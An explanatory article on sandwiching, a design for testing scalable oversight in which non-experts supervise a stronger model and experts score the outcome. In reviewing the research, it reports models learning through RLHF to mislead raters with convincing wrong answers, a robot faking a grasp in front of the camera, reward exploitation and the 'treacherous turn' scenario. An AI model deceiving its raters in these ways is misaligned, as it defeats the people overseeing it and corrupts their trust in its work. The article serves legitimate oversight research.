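# Sandwiching: testing scalable oversight with non-experts, a model and experts

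## The oversight problem and the 2021 proposal

Sandwiching is an experimental design for studying how people can supervise AI systems that are better than they are at a task. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, and the experts then judge how well the non-experts did. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed the design in 2021. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to users who lack the software expertise to specify or check what they ask a stronger model to build.

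The design belongs to a field called scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems that still work when the systems outperform their supervisors at the task. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, who wanted to make good use of limited human attention. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) applied it to systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Sandwiching addresses this later problem, in which the supervisor lacks ability and extra time alone may not help. Progress so far comes from limited settings, and *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production.

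### Training from human feedback

The difficulty starts with the way developers train models on tasks that have no automatic score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, worked out the modern form of the method on Atari games and simulated robots. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score R, on the assumption that

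P(person prefers A to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The system then trains to raise its predicted score while people continue comparing new clips. About an hour of this taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The method is attractive because people only have to recognise good behaviour, not demonstrate it or write a formula for it.

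But they do have to recognise it. The formula contains no term for whether A is better than B, so R measures what raters approve of. OpenAI's *learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI dealt with this by adding visual cues to the scene, which was possible because somebody had noticed the trick.

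The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes two kinds of error that can follow when nobody notices that raters cannot judge an answer. Raters may mark down a correct answer because they do not understand it, and training then discourages the model from going beyond what they can follow. They may also mark up a wrong answer because it looks convincing. The second error seems more worrying because it looks like progress to the developer.

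Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured that second error. They asked people to judge a language model's output before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), allowing three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten for a computer program, and compared the verdicts with stored correct answers. Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 on the programs, but correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before and 65.1% after in one version of the experiment. On programs the same rate rose by 18.3 points. Some of the trained model's programs were partly wrong but still passed every test the raters wrote.

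The models were small and the raters were hurried. For the programs, Wen and colleagues also rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, as a stand-in for how their raters checked code, so a gap between approval and correctness is not very surprising there. Still, ordinary training produced the effect without anyone instructing the model to mislead.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises a more general version of the worry in its discussion of using AI systems to do AI safety research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the ones that remain are disproportionately those that reviewers miss. A reviewer checking the final product will tend to miss them again.

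### Why the problem is hard to study in advance

It is hard to find a suitable case for testing an oversight technique. If people can check the model's work themselves, they don't need the technique. Bowman and colleagues made this complaint about the models of 2022, on which oversight techniques were often both unnecessary and cumbersome. But if nobody can check the work, nobody can tell whether the technique succeeded. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) described the same dilemma in terms of training. Developers who had an independent source of truth would simply train on it, while those without one cannot measure whether a technique led to the right answer.

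Waiting for more capable models before testing oversight techniques makes the problem worse. Once a model is better than everyone at a task, the first realistic test of a technique is also its first real use, and people discover mistakes through their consequences, if at all.

Cotra's proposal gets around this problem by relying on differences in what people can do. A question that one person can't answer may be routine for another, so a task can be too hard for a supervisor without being too hard for everyone.

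### Narrowly superhuman models and fuzzy tasks

Cotra's main example was GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. Its training text included a vast amount about symptoms and remedies, and Cotra thought it likely that the model could give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. By default, however, GPT-3 continued whatever text a user gave it, often in the manner of a random person on the internet, so it could answer a question about a rash with the kind of guess such a person might make. A user with less medical knowledge than the model therefore had to work out both how to get its best advice and how to tell whether the advice was its best.

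Cotra called a model narrowly superhuman if it was better at a particular task than some sizeable group of people, or could become so with the right training. The group might be crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk or users of the programming site Stack Overflow. "Superhuman" is a strong word for this, since doctors knew far more medicine than GPT-3, and Cotra granted in the discussion under the post that the name was awkward. She kept it because she wanted the work to be practice for the long-run aim of supervising models that are superhuman without qualification.

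The health example also assumes that GPT-3 had sound medical knowledge. One reader pointed out that the model might contain a fairly sound picture of medicine, with human-style errors added to imitate human writers. In that case, better supervision could bring out the sound part. But the model might instead contain a jumble of plausible medical sentences, with nothing to separate the good from the bad. Better questioning wouldn't help then, because the knowledge would have to come from outside the model. The reader suspected that the truth was somewhere in between. A sandwiching experiment can only succeed if the model has useful knowledge to draw out.

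Cotra wanted test cases in which the model beats people at the task and the task is also "fuzzy", meaning that no simple rule or program can supply an adequate training signal. Training on such tasks has to rely on human judgment. Examples include giving advice, summarising, answering questions and writing stories.

Go does not qualify, even though AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, plays better than any human and probably makes moves that the best players could not recognise as good. A computer can apply the rules of Go to determine who has won, and with enough training that signal is sufficient to bring out everything the program is capable of. No person has to judge a move, so the weakness of human judgment does not matter. Cotra thought that self-driving cars mostly failed to qualify as well, since simple measurements such as the distance to other cars or the position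 in the lane provide much of the training signal.

She added some rules of thumb. A project should start from an existing large model, preferably with well over a billion parameters (the numbers set during training), because a larger model is more likely to have unused ability. Making the model bigger does not count as progress, because the aim is to draw out the ability it already has. The result should also be useful to somebody, partly as a check that the task was hard enough to be worth doing.

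### The sandwich

Sandwiching starts with a fuzzy task and two groups of people, one less capable at the task than the model and one more capable. Researchers then try to find ways to help the less capable group reproduce the judgments of the more capable one.

Cotra gave three examples, each with two stages. In the first stage, experts train the model with their demonstrations and feedback. In the second, researchers try to match that performance using a process that non-experts can carry out.

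| Task | Who trains the model first | Who must then match the result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions that solve simple puzzles | Expert software engineers | People who cannot code, or could not solve the puzzles themselves |
| Answering long-form questions in a field such as economics or physics | Experts in the field | People who know very little about it |
| Translating between English and French | People fluent in both languages | People fluent in one who barely know the other, or who have only a dictionary for it |

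The expert stage sets a target for the non-experts and shows that the model can reach it. If the non-experts start from the same model and end up with a worse translator, the shortfall must come from their supervision, because the model has already done better when experts supervised it.

Cotra did not expect non-experts to manage this unaided. She thought the solution would combine four kinds of help:

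- Researchers could train other models to improve the non-experts' judgment, for example by explaining technical terms or by finding and summarising relevant papers.
- They could break a problem into pieces and divide it among many people.
- They could get the model to explain what it is doing in simpler terms, connected to things the overseers already understand.
- They could train the human workers better, and find ways of separating their sound judgments from noise and mistakes.

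The second and fourth of these are matters of organisation that any large survey or labelling project has to handle. The help from models is riskier, because a non-expert who cannot check the model's answer may not be able to check its explanation either. Cotra linked simpler explanations to debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a less informed judge, so that each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

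### What the summarization work had achieved

When Cotra wrote, the closest thing to an existing example was *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-3-type language models to summarise Reddit posts, using comparisons between pairs of summaries much as Christiano and colleagues had used pairs of clips. Raters preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

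So the model had surpassed the people whose examples it started from but, in Cotra's view, had not really surpassed the people who rated it, which is the harder and more relevant step. She allowed a modest exception because Stiennon and colleagues had trained their raters carefully, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work, which got better results out of human judgment than a careless version of the method would have. The agreement figures support her reading. Raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%, a difference within the margin of error. Judging these summaries may have been difficult, but there was no sign that the raters lacked knowledge that somebody else had.

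Cotra set two further tests for a complete project. The first was scalability, meaning that the human effort should not have to grow much if the model became ten or a hundred times larger. The summarization method was general enough that it might pass, though Stiennon and colleagues had not explicitly argued that it would. The second test, which they had begun to address, was to understand the trained model's behaviour and fix whatever had gone wrong with it. When they optimized a model too hard for high reward scores, the summaries got worse, and eventually the scores became negatively correlated with raters' preferences. A penalty for straying too far from the original model limited this problem. They also named tasks that humans cannot easily evaluate as a direction for future work, and sandwiching is one way to pursue it.

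### The case for practice

Cotra's main argument for the proposal was that if people will eventually have to supervise models more capable than they are, they should practise on the nearest thing available. She expected this to produce mundane but important know-how about which raters to choose, how to train them and how to phrase the questions. It would also yield more helpful AI assistants for the difficult period ahead. It might even uncover or test a lasting solution, in the hope that techniques that worked in sandwiching experiments would keep working outside them.

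Cotra compared this with other research then common in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Conceptual work mostly looked for a single solution that would hold at any level of capability. She found it vague and hard to make progress on without a rare kind of inspiration, and thought that funders and reviewers had trouble judging it. Experiments in toy environments, such as games and small artificial grid worlds, could clearly show failures, such as a system exploiting a flaw in its own reward. But she doubted that their lessons would carry over to large models as well as lessons learned on large models would. Mainstream research on reliability and on the inner workings of networks did use fairly large models, but it did not focus specifically on cases where the model knows more than its supervisor. She also estimated that a strong software engineer could retrain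 for the new work in six to twelve months, so the field could grow.

Some of Cotra's objections to her own proposal have force. She accepted that her projects were not designed to detect a "treacherous turn", a scenario feared in the alignment literature in which a model behaves well during training and turns on its overseers afterwards. She hoped that milder versions would appear first and that people doing practical work would be well placed to spot them. She had a better answer to the objection that companies already work to make models useful. A company would hire the best supervisors it could find, whereas a sandwiching project deliberately does without them.

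A commenter on the post was harsher, and thought that any project that judged its own success purely by human feedback was doomed because it would select for work that looks good. The commenter exempted sandwiching, calling it the most promising idea in the post, but saw an 80% chance that nobody would solve it in a general way without major conceptual progress. Cotra replied that little effort had gone into the problem so far, and that it could still turn out to be anything from fairly easy to very hard. The commenter answered that people have faced very similar problems for centuries. A business owner who knows no law works with a lawyer who does not know exactly what the owner wants, and together they still tend to produce a worse contract than an owner who happens to know the law. The analogy leaves out that AI models might eventually provide a cheap equivalent to a year of legal study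 or a team of assistants to go through every clause, neither of which a client can afford for one contract.

### An earlier design with people in every role

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) credit sandwiching to Cotra but say that Irving and Askell anticipated it in 2019, a claim that is about half right.

The relevant design is Irving and Askell's domain expert debate. Two experts in a field argue in front of a layperson about a question whose answer the experts, or their field as a whole, agree on. One expert defends that answer and the other lies. The technique succeeds if the layperson sides with the honest expert. Language models of the time could not hold such a debate, so people played the part of the AI. Irving and Askell describe a few informal trials on questions from theoretical computer science. In one, the layperson judging the debate had misunderstood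 the question and believed the liar. In the next, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest debater. Irving and Askell offered these trials as illustrations rather than data.

As in Cotra's proposal, the experimenters know the answer but the overseer does not, and the experimenters use it only to check whether the overseer reached it. Irving and Askell recommended starting with questions of this kind to resolve the dilemma about sources of truth.

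Their design involves no model and no training, so it cannot show whether non-experts can draw out an ability that a model already has. It has two levels of knowledge rather than Cotra's three, because the people who advise the judge are themselves the experts. It also tests only debate, whereas Cotra left the choice of technique open. It is therefore fair to say that the scoring method prefigured Cotra's proposal, but too generous to say so of the whole design. For the translation example, Cotra pointed to a different forerunner, 2018 work by Lample and colleagues, which did not use human feedback.

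Bowman and colleagues still described her own version as untested in November 2022, when they published an experiment on a relaxed form of it.

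## The three parties and the required order of their abilities

Before running their sandwiching experiment, Bowman and colleagues had to decide who counts as an expert, who counts as a non-expert, and what the model between them must be able to do.

The experts have all the skills and knowledge they need to oversee the model's work on the task, and they make a good-faith effort to do so. Bowman and colleagues treat the experts' judgment as an upper bound on the quality of supervision the model could get, and use it only as a reference for scoring.

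The model has most or all of the skills and knowledge the task requires, but it doesn't reliably use them. When researchers test it in a straightforward way, it does significantly worse than the experts.

The non-experts understand the task and want it done well, but they lack a crucial skill or piece of knowledge. Without help, they can't reliably do the task or judge the model's attempts at it. Supervision is hard because they can't reliably judge the attempts. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can still check a finished grid in a minute, so supervising a sudoku model takes no special technique. In the discussion under her 2021 post, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra argued that nobody had yet published work on a model that could outperform both its trainers' demonstrations and their judgment.

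Four accuracies describe the outcome of an experiment. U is the accuracy of unaided non-experts, M that of the model alone, T that of the team of non-expert and model, and E that of the experts. On questions with known answers, each is the percentage correct. The design requires U < M < E, and an oversight technique looks useful if T exceeds both U and M. Bowman and colleagues also want the non-experts to have justified confidence in their results, which researchers have to measure separately because accuracy does not capture it.

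### Two ways for a model to be in the middle

The condition U < M < E is ambiguous because a model's ability can mean two things. It can mean what the model does when someone simply asks, which is how researchers normally measure M. It can also mean latent ability, which is what the model could do after modest prompting or training with good data. The invented figures below illustrate how much the two can differ.

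| Invented task | Unaided non-experts (U) | Model when simply asked (M) | Model's latent ability | Experts (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax questions | 55% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Chemistry questions | 45% | 60% | 62% | 90% |
| Contract questions | 45% | 60% | 95% | 90% |

On the tax questions, the model does worse than the non-experts when simply asked, so it fails the condition on shown performance. But it could reach 80%, and non-experts who learned how to elicit that performance would gain 25 points. Cotra had this situation in mind with GPT-3 and health advice. On the contract questions, the model's shown performance is between that of the non-experts and the experts, but its latent ability exceeds that of the experts, who may then be unable to score its best work.

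On the chemistry questions, the model meets the requirement under both readings, but this would be the least useful of the three experiments because the model already shows all but two points of its ability.

Bowman and colleagues' definition of the model mostly follows the latent reading. The model must have the necessary skills and perform visibly worse than the experts, but it does not have to beat the non-experts when simply prompted. Their own experiment would have failed such a requirement on exam questions, where the simply prompted model and the unaided participants tied.

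### Misalignment and inability

The model's shortfall against the experts has two parts:

E − M = (E − latent ability) + (latent ability − M).

The first bracket is inability and the second is misalignment, meaning that the model could do better but doesn't. For the tax questions the sum is 40, of which 10 is inability and 30 is misalignment. For the chemistry questions it is 30, of which 28 is inability and 2 is misalignment.

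Only misalignment is a supervision problem. Even a perfect technique could get only two more points out of the chemistry model, and researchers who hadn't checked the model's latent ability might conclude that their technique was bad. The remaining 28 points would have to come from a better model or from the non-experts. Supervising a model that doesn't know any chemistry is also poor practice for supervising models that know more than people do.

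As a working definition, Bowman and colleagues call a system capable of a task if some small-to-moderate intervention, such as fine-tuning (further training) or prompting with a moderate amount of high-quality examples, can make it perform well. They call it misaligned if it is capable but performs poorly when someone simply asks it the question without giving examples.

This is a weak sense of "misaligned" that doesn't require bad intent. A model might respond to a quiz question with another quiz question because quizzes in its training text come in lists. If a few examples get it to answer instead, the model was misaligned by this definition, even if it had no way to infer that the user wanted an answer.

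*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the programming model Codex, gives a stricter definition. It also counts a model as capable if prompting or a comparatively small amount of fine-tuning can bring out the behaviour. But to be "intent misaligned", a capable model must be able to distinguish situations in which the user wants one output from those in which the user wants the other, and the quiz model might not be able to do that.

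Codex tended to write worse code than it was capable of when the prompt contained subtle bugs, presumably because buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code in its training data. The gap grew with model size. This is a real example of the second bracket, and it counts against the hope that larger models will close the gap unaided.

When people working with a model outperform the model alone, the improvement is weaker evidence of misalignment. Bowman and colleagues took such an improvement as prima facie evidence of some misalignment in their model. But they had chosen exam questions partly because they expected the model to know many facts and combine them poorly, leaving the human something to contribute. To the extent that the humans supplied reasoning the model lacked, they were making up for its inability.

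### Training on the ground truth

*Some criteria for sandwiching projects*, a 2021 post that the Alignment Newsletter attributes to Daniel Ziegler, suggested a more direct test. Ziegler was an engineer on OpenAI's alignment team and later led a team at the research group Redwood Research, according to the AXRP podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). He proposed training a copy of the model directly on the ground truth that will later be used to score the experiment. If the copy does much better than the non-experts, the model was capable of outperforming them. He warned that this could be expensive.

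Cotra's expert stage in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* serves the same purpose. One commenter worried that this made the problem too easy, because anyone who wanted expert medical advice from GPT-3 could fine-tune it on a corpus of expert medical advice. But in a sandwiching experiment, that corpus can be used only to set the target, which the non-experts have to reach without it.

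A harder problem is that training can teach a model new abilities as well as bring out those it already has. Suppose the tax model rises from 50% to 80% after training on thousands of expert answers. It may have known the tax code all along or just learned it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that neither the gain nor the kind of training, whether imitation or reinforcement learning, is enough to tell which happened. Imitating good answers can also teach a model something new, because the answers may come from a stronger model or from a search that the model could not have carried out itself.

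Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, look at how much a model has to absorb from the training data on its way to the final score. They measure the model's loss on each example in bits, with a lower loss when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The excess description length is

EDL = (sum of the losses on n training examples, each measured before the model trains on it) − n × (average loss of the finished model on new examples).

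Two invented models both start with a loss of 2 bits, equivalent to a 25% chance of the right answer, and finish at 0.2 bits, or about 87%. Each trains on 1,000 examples. One stays at 2 bits for ten examples and then drops immediately to 0.2, so its EDL is 10 × 1.8 = 18 bits. The other improves steadily over all 1,000, so its loss averages 0.9 bits above the final level and its EDL is about 900 bits. Comparing the models only before and after training would not distinguish them. The 18-bit model probably had the ability already and only needed to learn what the task was.

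Teaching tends to be slow because the examples have to cover the subject. If a task depends on 100 separate facts and each training example contains one at random, it takes about 520 examples on average for every fact to appear. Donoway and colleagues present such cases as toy models, and real training mixes several effects at once. An early improvement may also just reflect learning the answer format, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself. EDL depends on the training method, so researchers need to keep the method fixed when they compare models.

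For sandwiching, this means the test works best with little data. A large gain from fifty expert examples is good evidence of latent ability, but the same gain from fifty thousand is much harder to interpret. In their definition, Bowman and colleagues write "a moderate amount", which could be anywhere between the two.

### Ziegler's four criteria

Ziegler's post lists four things that a sandwiching project needs, most of which concern the choice of task.

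Sandwiching needs an aligned metric, a way of scoring based on experts or some other source of ground truth. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter and worked at DeepMind, noted that Ziegler put less emphasis than Cotra on fuzzy tasks, where such a metric is hard to find. Shah did not think the two approaches were incompatible, since a project on a fuzzy task still has to measure its progress somehow.

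The model must also be capable of doing better than the labellers, the people whose judgments will train it. Researchers can arrange this by choosing labellers who lack expertise in a field such as law or medicine, or by limiting their time or how much they can read. Ziegler thought artificial limits would weaken the comparison with future models, though researchers would still learn a lot. Real gaps in expertise seemed more interesting to him, but in 2021 he feared it would be hard to find strong enough models.

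There must also be headroom, meaning that simple methods that use only the labellers, such as training the model on their feedback, should fall well short of the best result the same model could support. A gap between latent ability and M is not enough. If training on the non-experts' own ratings raised the tax model from 50% to 76%, a cleverer technique could gain only the remaining four of the original 30 points. Ziegler added that the shortfall should come mainly from a misaligned objective, not merely from the model's inability.

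Ziegler distinguished a weak and a strong form of headroom. In the weak form, a more capable model gets better results, but much better results are possible without making the model more capable. He put the summarization work by Stiennon and colleagues in this class. In the strong form, more capable models do no better with the simple methods, or remain far below the best possible result however capable they become. Ziegler accepted the weak form but preferred the strong one, because it probably indicates a larger alignment problem and looks more like the problem he expected later. The Codex result falls between the two. A gap that widens with model size is a bad sign, but a larger model can still write better code while the gap widens, as long as its latent ability improves faster than its code.

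Finally, a project needs a natural plan of attack, meaning an approach that researchers expect to make the model better than its labellers. Ziegler wanted this approach to be as simple as possible, without elaborate schemes for splitting problems into sub-problems until someone had shown they were necessary. He was willing to use methods that suited only one task or would eventually stop working for stronger models, whereas Cotra had made scalability one of her tests. He wasn't very confident about this ordering of priorities and said he had given generality and scalability much more weight in the past.

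### Labellers who see only snippets

Ziegler applied the criteria to an example in which a model answers questions about a document that nearly fills its context, the amount of text it can take in at once. Each labeller sees only snippets of about 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The questions are fairly simple, but answering them requires information from several parts of the document.

He gave the project 5 out of 5 for its metric because people who read the whole document can decide whether an answer is right. These readers are the experts here, and their only advantage over the labellers is that they have read the rest of the text.

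The model criterion received a score of 3. The model would be superhuman only compared with people under a somewhat artificial restriction. Questions that were too hard for the labellers but within the model's ability could also be hard to find. If a single snippet contains the answer, oversight is too easy, and if the answer requires combining many passages, the models of the time might not manage it.

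Headroom got the lowest score, 2. The obvious baselines were to ask the model directly, or to train it on documents short enough for the labellers to read in full and then give it long ones. Ziegler worried that a better training objective might not improve much on either. He also expected that using a larger model would be one of the best ways to improve the results, so the project would meet only the weak form of the criterion.

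The plan of attack, which came from William Saunders, scored 4. It used three models. The first, a judge, learns to check whether a snippet supports an answer. The second reads the whole document and learns to pick the quotation most likely to convince the judge. The third learns to choose the answer with the best supporting evidence. The plan could fail when a passage becomes relevant only in light of two or three others, or when a quotation is misleading out of context. Ziegler also acknowledged that simpler approaches might exist.

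The scores add up to 14 out of 20, but the total is not a sensible way to read them, because without headroom even an excellent metric would only show that no technique made much difference.

### Hard cases

A non-expert sometimes knows the answer. The definition allows this, since it only says that non-experts cannot do the task reliably, but it affects what U means. If the tax questions have four options and a person either knows the answer or guesses at random, a score of 55% implies that the person knows 40% of the answers, because 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.55. On the questions the person knows, they can simply check the model's work, so success there is weak evidence about oversight. In an extreme case, two of Bowman and colleagues' ten participants did better unaided than the model's best result. The researchers excluded both from the results and acknowledged that this made it harder to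 observe cases in which the model's help is useless. It would be better to screen people before the experiment, on similar questions that don't count.

Experts can disagree or be wrong. If the experts' answer is wrong for one question in ten, a team that always finds the truth will score about 90%, and a team that reproduces the experts' mistakes will score 100%. In the summarization work, researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons. A team that agreed with one of them at that rate would be doing as well as another researcher, and nobody could use those labels to show that it was doing better.

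Sometimes no expert knows the right answer, but several can rule out wrong ones. A cardiologist may not know what illness a patient has but still be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgments alone. Suppose each question has K options and an expert rules out one wrong option, with each wrong option equally likely to be ruled out. If the model picks the ruled-out option on a fraction q of the questions, its estimated accuracy is 1 − (K − 1)q. With four options and q = 10%, the estimate is 70%. People who supply such labels don't meet Bowman and colleagues' definition of an expert, but together they can provide a usable ground truth. However, experts who choose which option to rule out will probably choose the most obviously wrong one, which violates the equal-likelihood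 assumption. The model rarely picks that option, so the estimate will be too high.

A model may be strong on some questions and weak on others. The participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and its long chains of reasoning. On a test that is half facts and half arithmetic, for example, the non-experts might score 30% on the facts, while the model and the experts both score 90%. On the arithmetic, the non-experts might score 80%, the model 30% and the experts 90%. The averages are then U = 55%, M = 60% and E = 90%, which is the required order, but the order does not hold on either half. A team that accepts every fact from the model and does all the arithmetic by hand would score 85%, which is 25 points better than the model, without supervising the model on any question. Researchers should therefore check the order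 within each kind of question as well as on average.

The three parties may also know different things, in which case they can't be ranked on a single scale. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, the non-expert knows what a website should be like and the model knows how to write professional requirements for it. The score is the share of the user's intended requirements that end up in the finished document. With GPT-5 as the model and another model playing the users, the score was 0.503 after an ordinary conversation and 0.670 after a structured series of multiple-choice and ranking questions. The shortfall in the ordinary conversation has a different source from the one in Cotra's health example. GPT-5 could not have known the user's unstated wishes, so a good part of its failure came from missing information that an expert would also have had to ask for.

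## Keeping expert knowledge out until the scoring

Sandwiching only works if the experts do nothing until the non-experts have finished, and if nothing the experts have written or labelled is used to guide the non-experts or train their model. John Wentworth, the commenter who made the 80% prediction, expected many readers of Cotra's post to miss this requirement, even though it was what made the problem interesting. Cotra agreed with the requirement and said she should have emphasised it more.

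The restriction matters because the non-experts represent the position everyone will be in once a model surpasses every human expert in a subject. No expert will then be able to write its training examples or correct its supervisors. Suppose laypeople train a health model with the help of a thousand answers that doctors wrote. The model may give excellent advice, but it is hard to tell what the laypeople contributed. The result might only confirm that a model can learn medicine from doctors.

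The expert stage in Cotra's examples doesn't break the rule as long as the non-experts start from a copy of the model that has not had the experts' training.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

Bowman and colleagues describe a sandwiching research programme as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to get the model to do the task well, look at what it does and try again until they are convinced that it performs satisfactorily. The experts review the result only after that. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight technique in light of the experts' verdict and run the inner loop again. At the end of the outer loop, the researchers judge whether any version of that type of technique is good enough and, if not, how often it fails and how harmful its failures are likely to be.

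The non-experts decide when the inner loop ends, and this decision is part of the test. If they stop because an unreliable model looks fine to them, the technique has failed, even if another week of work would have fixed the model.

Correct answers can improve results substantially even when they are used only to decide when to stop training. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained large language models on labels from much smaller ones, with the small model in the non-expert's role. The large model often improved at first and then got worse as it picked up the small model's mistakes. They measured success as the share of the accuracy gap closed between the small model and a large model trained on correct answers. Using the correct answers only to choose when to stop raised this share by about 5 percentage points on a task of predicting which chatbot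 replies people prefer. On standard language tasks, it raised the share by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 compared with stopping when the small model's own labels suggested it. Burns and colleagues call this cheating and don't count it as a valid method.

The inner loop eventually has to work without the outer one, because nobody can run the outer loop when a model is better than every expert. Bowman and colleagues want techniques that people can carry out confidently and correctly "on the first attempt", across many tasks and with increasingly capable models.

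Researchers develop the technique in the outer loop, and they learn something about the experts' judgments on every pass. Some of the apparent progress will be luck. Suppose they try 20 versions of a technique, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and score each version on 100 questions. If the versions make independent errors, the best score will be about 78% on average. On a fresh set of questions, the version that got it would average 70%.

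Expert knowledge can still influence the results when a technique is tested on fresh questions. Suppose the experts mark down a team's answers on tax law, and the researchers respond by telling participants to always ask the model about exemptions. The technique now works better on tax questions, including new ones, but part of the improvement came from the experts' scoring. The same instruction won't help anyone supervise a model on chemistry. To find out how much of the technique is general, researchers have to try it on a task they didn't use to develop it, preferably with new participants.

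Burns and colleagues scored their methods against correct answers many times while improving them, but took the precaution of keeping their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of their 22 language tasks out of that process. This precaution is easier to take with models as supervisors than with people, who are slow and expensive and remember what they learned last time.

### How expert knowledge leaks in

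Few experiments keep expert knowledge out completely. How much a leak matters depends on where it enters, because different leaks undermine different conclusions.

Researchers often put a few solved examples in a model's prompt to show it what kind of answer they want. If experts supplied the answers, some of the model's performance comes from their knowledge. Bowman and colleagues used such examples in one of their tests of the model alone, and warned that the result might be stronger than anything achievable without experts. Because the examples helped the model alone, they made the comparison harder for the human-model team and don't cast doubt on the team's advantage. Using the same examples in the non-experts' own prompts would be a more serious problem, since it would undermine the claim that non-experts can get this performance from the model by themselves. Burns and colleagues found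 that prompts with a weak supervisor's labels worked less well than prompts with correct ones, so non-experts who write their own examples should expect a smaller gain than expert examples would give.

Telling participants the correct answer after each question, as Bowman and colleagues did, weakens the conclusion that non-experts can recognise when their method has become reliable. Participants could practise on a different task instead.

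Reference books are a harder case, and the sources differ on whether to allow them. Bowman and colleagues forbid existing materials written by experts, including the medical literature in their version of the health example. But Cotra allows a dictionary in her translation example, and she suggested, as one kind of help, a model that finds and summarises relevant papers.

A total ban on reference works seems too strict, because people who supervise very capable models will still have libraries, though the libraries may not contain the answers. A dictionary seems acceptable because it explains words without settling whether a long passage is well translated. A medical textbook, however, may state the right treatment. If non-experts succeed with such a book, they show that they can check a model against what experts have already written. This would be useful in practice, but it is weak evidence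 that they could supervise a model on subjects where nobody has written anything reliable. Researchers would also have to give the book to the group working without the model, or they could credit the model with gains that came from the book.

The researchers' own knowledge is harder to notice because it enters through the experiment's design. They write the instructions, choose how to split up the task and decide which kinds of mistake to warn people about. Cotra asked that the procedure not rely on the researchers' understanding of the subject in a way that wouldn't carry over to other subjects. If it does, the experiment may still show that the technique works on this task, but not that it would work on one the researchers don't understand.

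In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, where a model questions users about the website they want, some expert knowledge enters before the scoring, though this is a mild case. The hidden requirements documents used for scoring all have the same five sections, based on established practice in software engineering, and the model's tree of questions starts from the same five headings. The technique therefore starts with a professional outline of what to ask about. This is sensible design for a tool, but an unfamiliar kind of work might not come with such an outline.

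The last way expert knowledge can get in is through the model's own training, and this is probably the hardest to prevent. Bowman and colleagues point out that multiple-choice questions like theirs are fairly common on the web, so their model had to some extent already had supervised training for the task. Burns and colleagues call this problem pretraining leakage. Their models had very likely been trained on simple science questions similar to those in the test, so their good answers may have partly reproduced what people had written. A future model might have learned things that no person wrote down, and those could be harder to draw out. This leakage weakens the inference from "non-experts got expert-level answers out of this model" to "non-experts could get better-than-expert answers out of a later one".

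Training data can still carry expertise after the labels are removed. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues gave the large model extra training on pairs of chatbot replies with the human preference labels removed. This closed roughly another 10 to 20 percentage points of the gap. But people or stronger models had written some of the replies, so the model could still learn from the text what good answers look like.

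Burns and colleagues also ran a small test with much less of this leakage. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise newer vision models that had learned from images without category labels. The newer models still did considerably better than AlexNet. So weak supervision can draw out an ability that a model did not get from labelled examples, at least in image recognition, which is a very different task from giving medical advice.

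Charlie Steiner suggested a more direct remedy in a discussion of training models on legal text. Researchers would withhold most of the text about a topic, such as the use of a particular technology, so that the model starts out bad at predicting it. They would then test whether feedback from people who know little about the topic could help the model do better than those people could alone. The withheld text would provide the ground truth. But withholding it also removes much of the knowledge that sandwiching is supposed to draw out. The model would have to work out the topic from related ones, and if it failed, researchers might not know whether the cause was poor feedback or the model's lack of knowledge.

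### Whether experts and non-experts want the same thing

Keeping the experts out until the scoring is useful only if their verdict is the right one to score against. Bowman and colleagues define the two groups as sharing a goal and differing only in knowledge and skill, so the non-experts should agree with the experts once they know what the experts know.

This is plausible for translation or tax law. But suppose the experts and non-experts want different things in 20% of cases. A team that always gets what the non-experts want will score only 80% against the experts' judgments, and the missing 20 points will look like a failure of oversight. A technique that persuaded the non-experts to adopt the experts' values would score higher, even though it had overridden the people it was meant to help.

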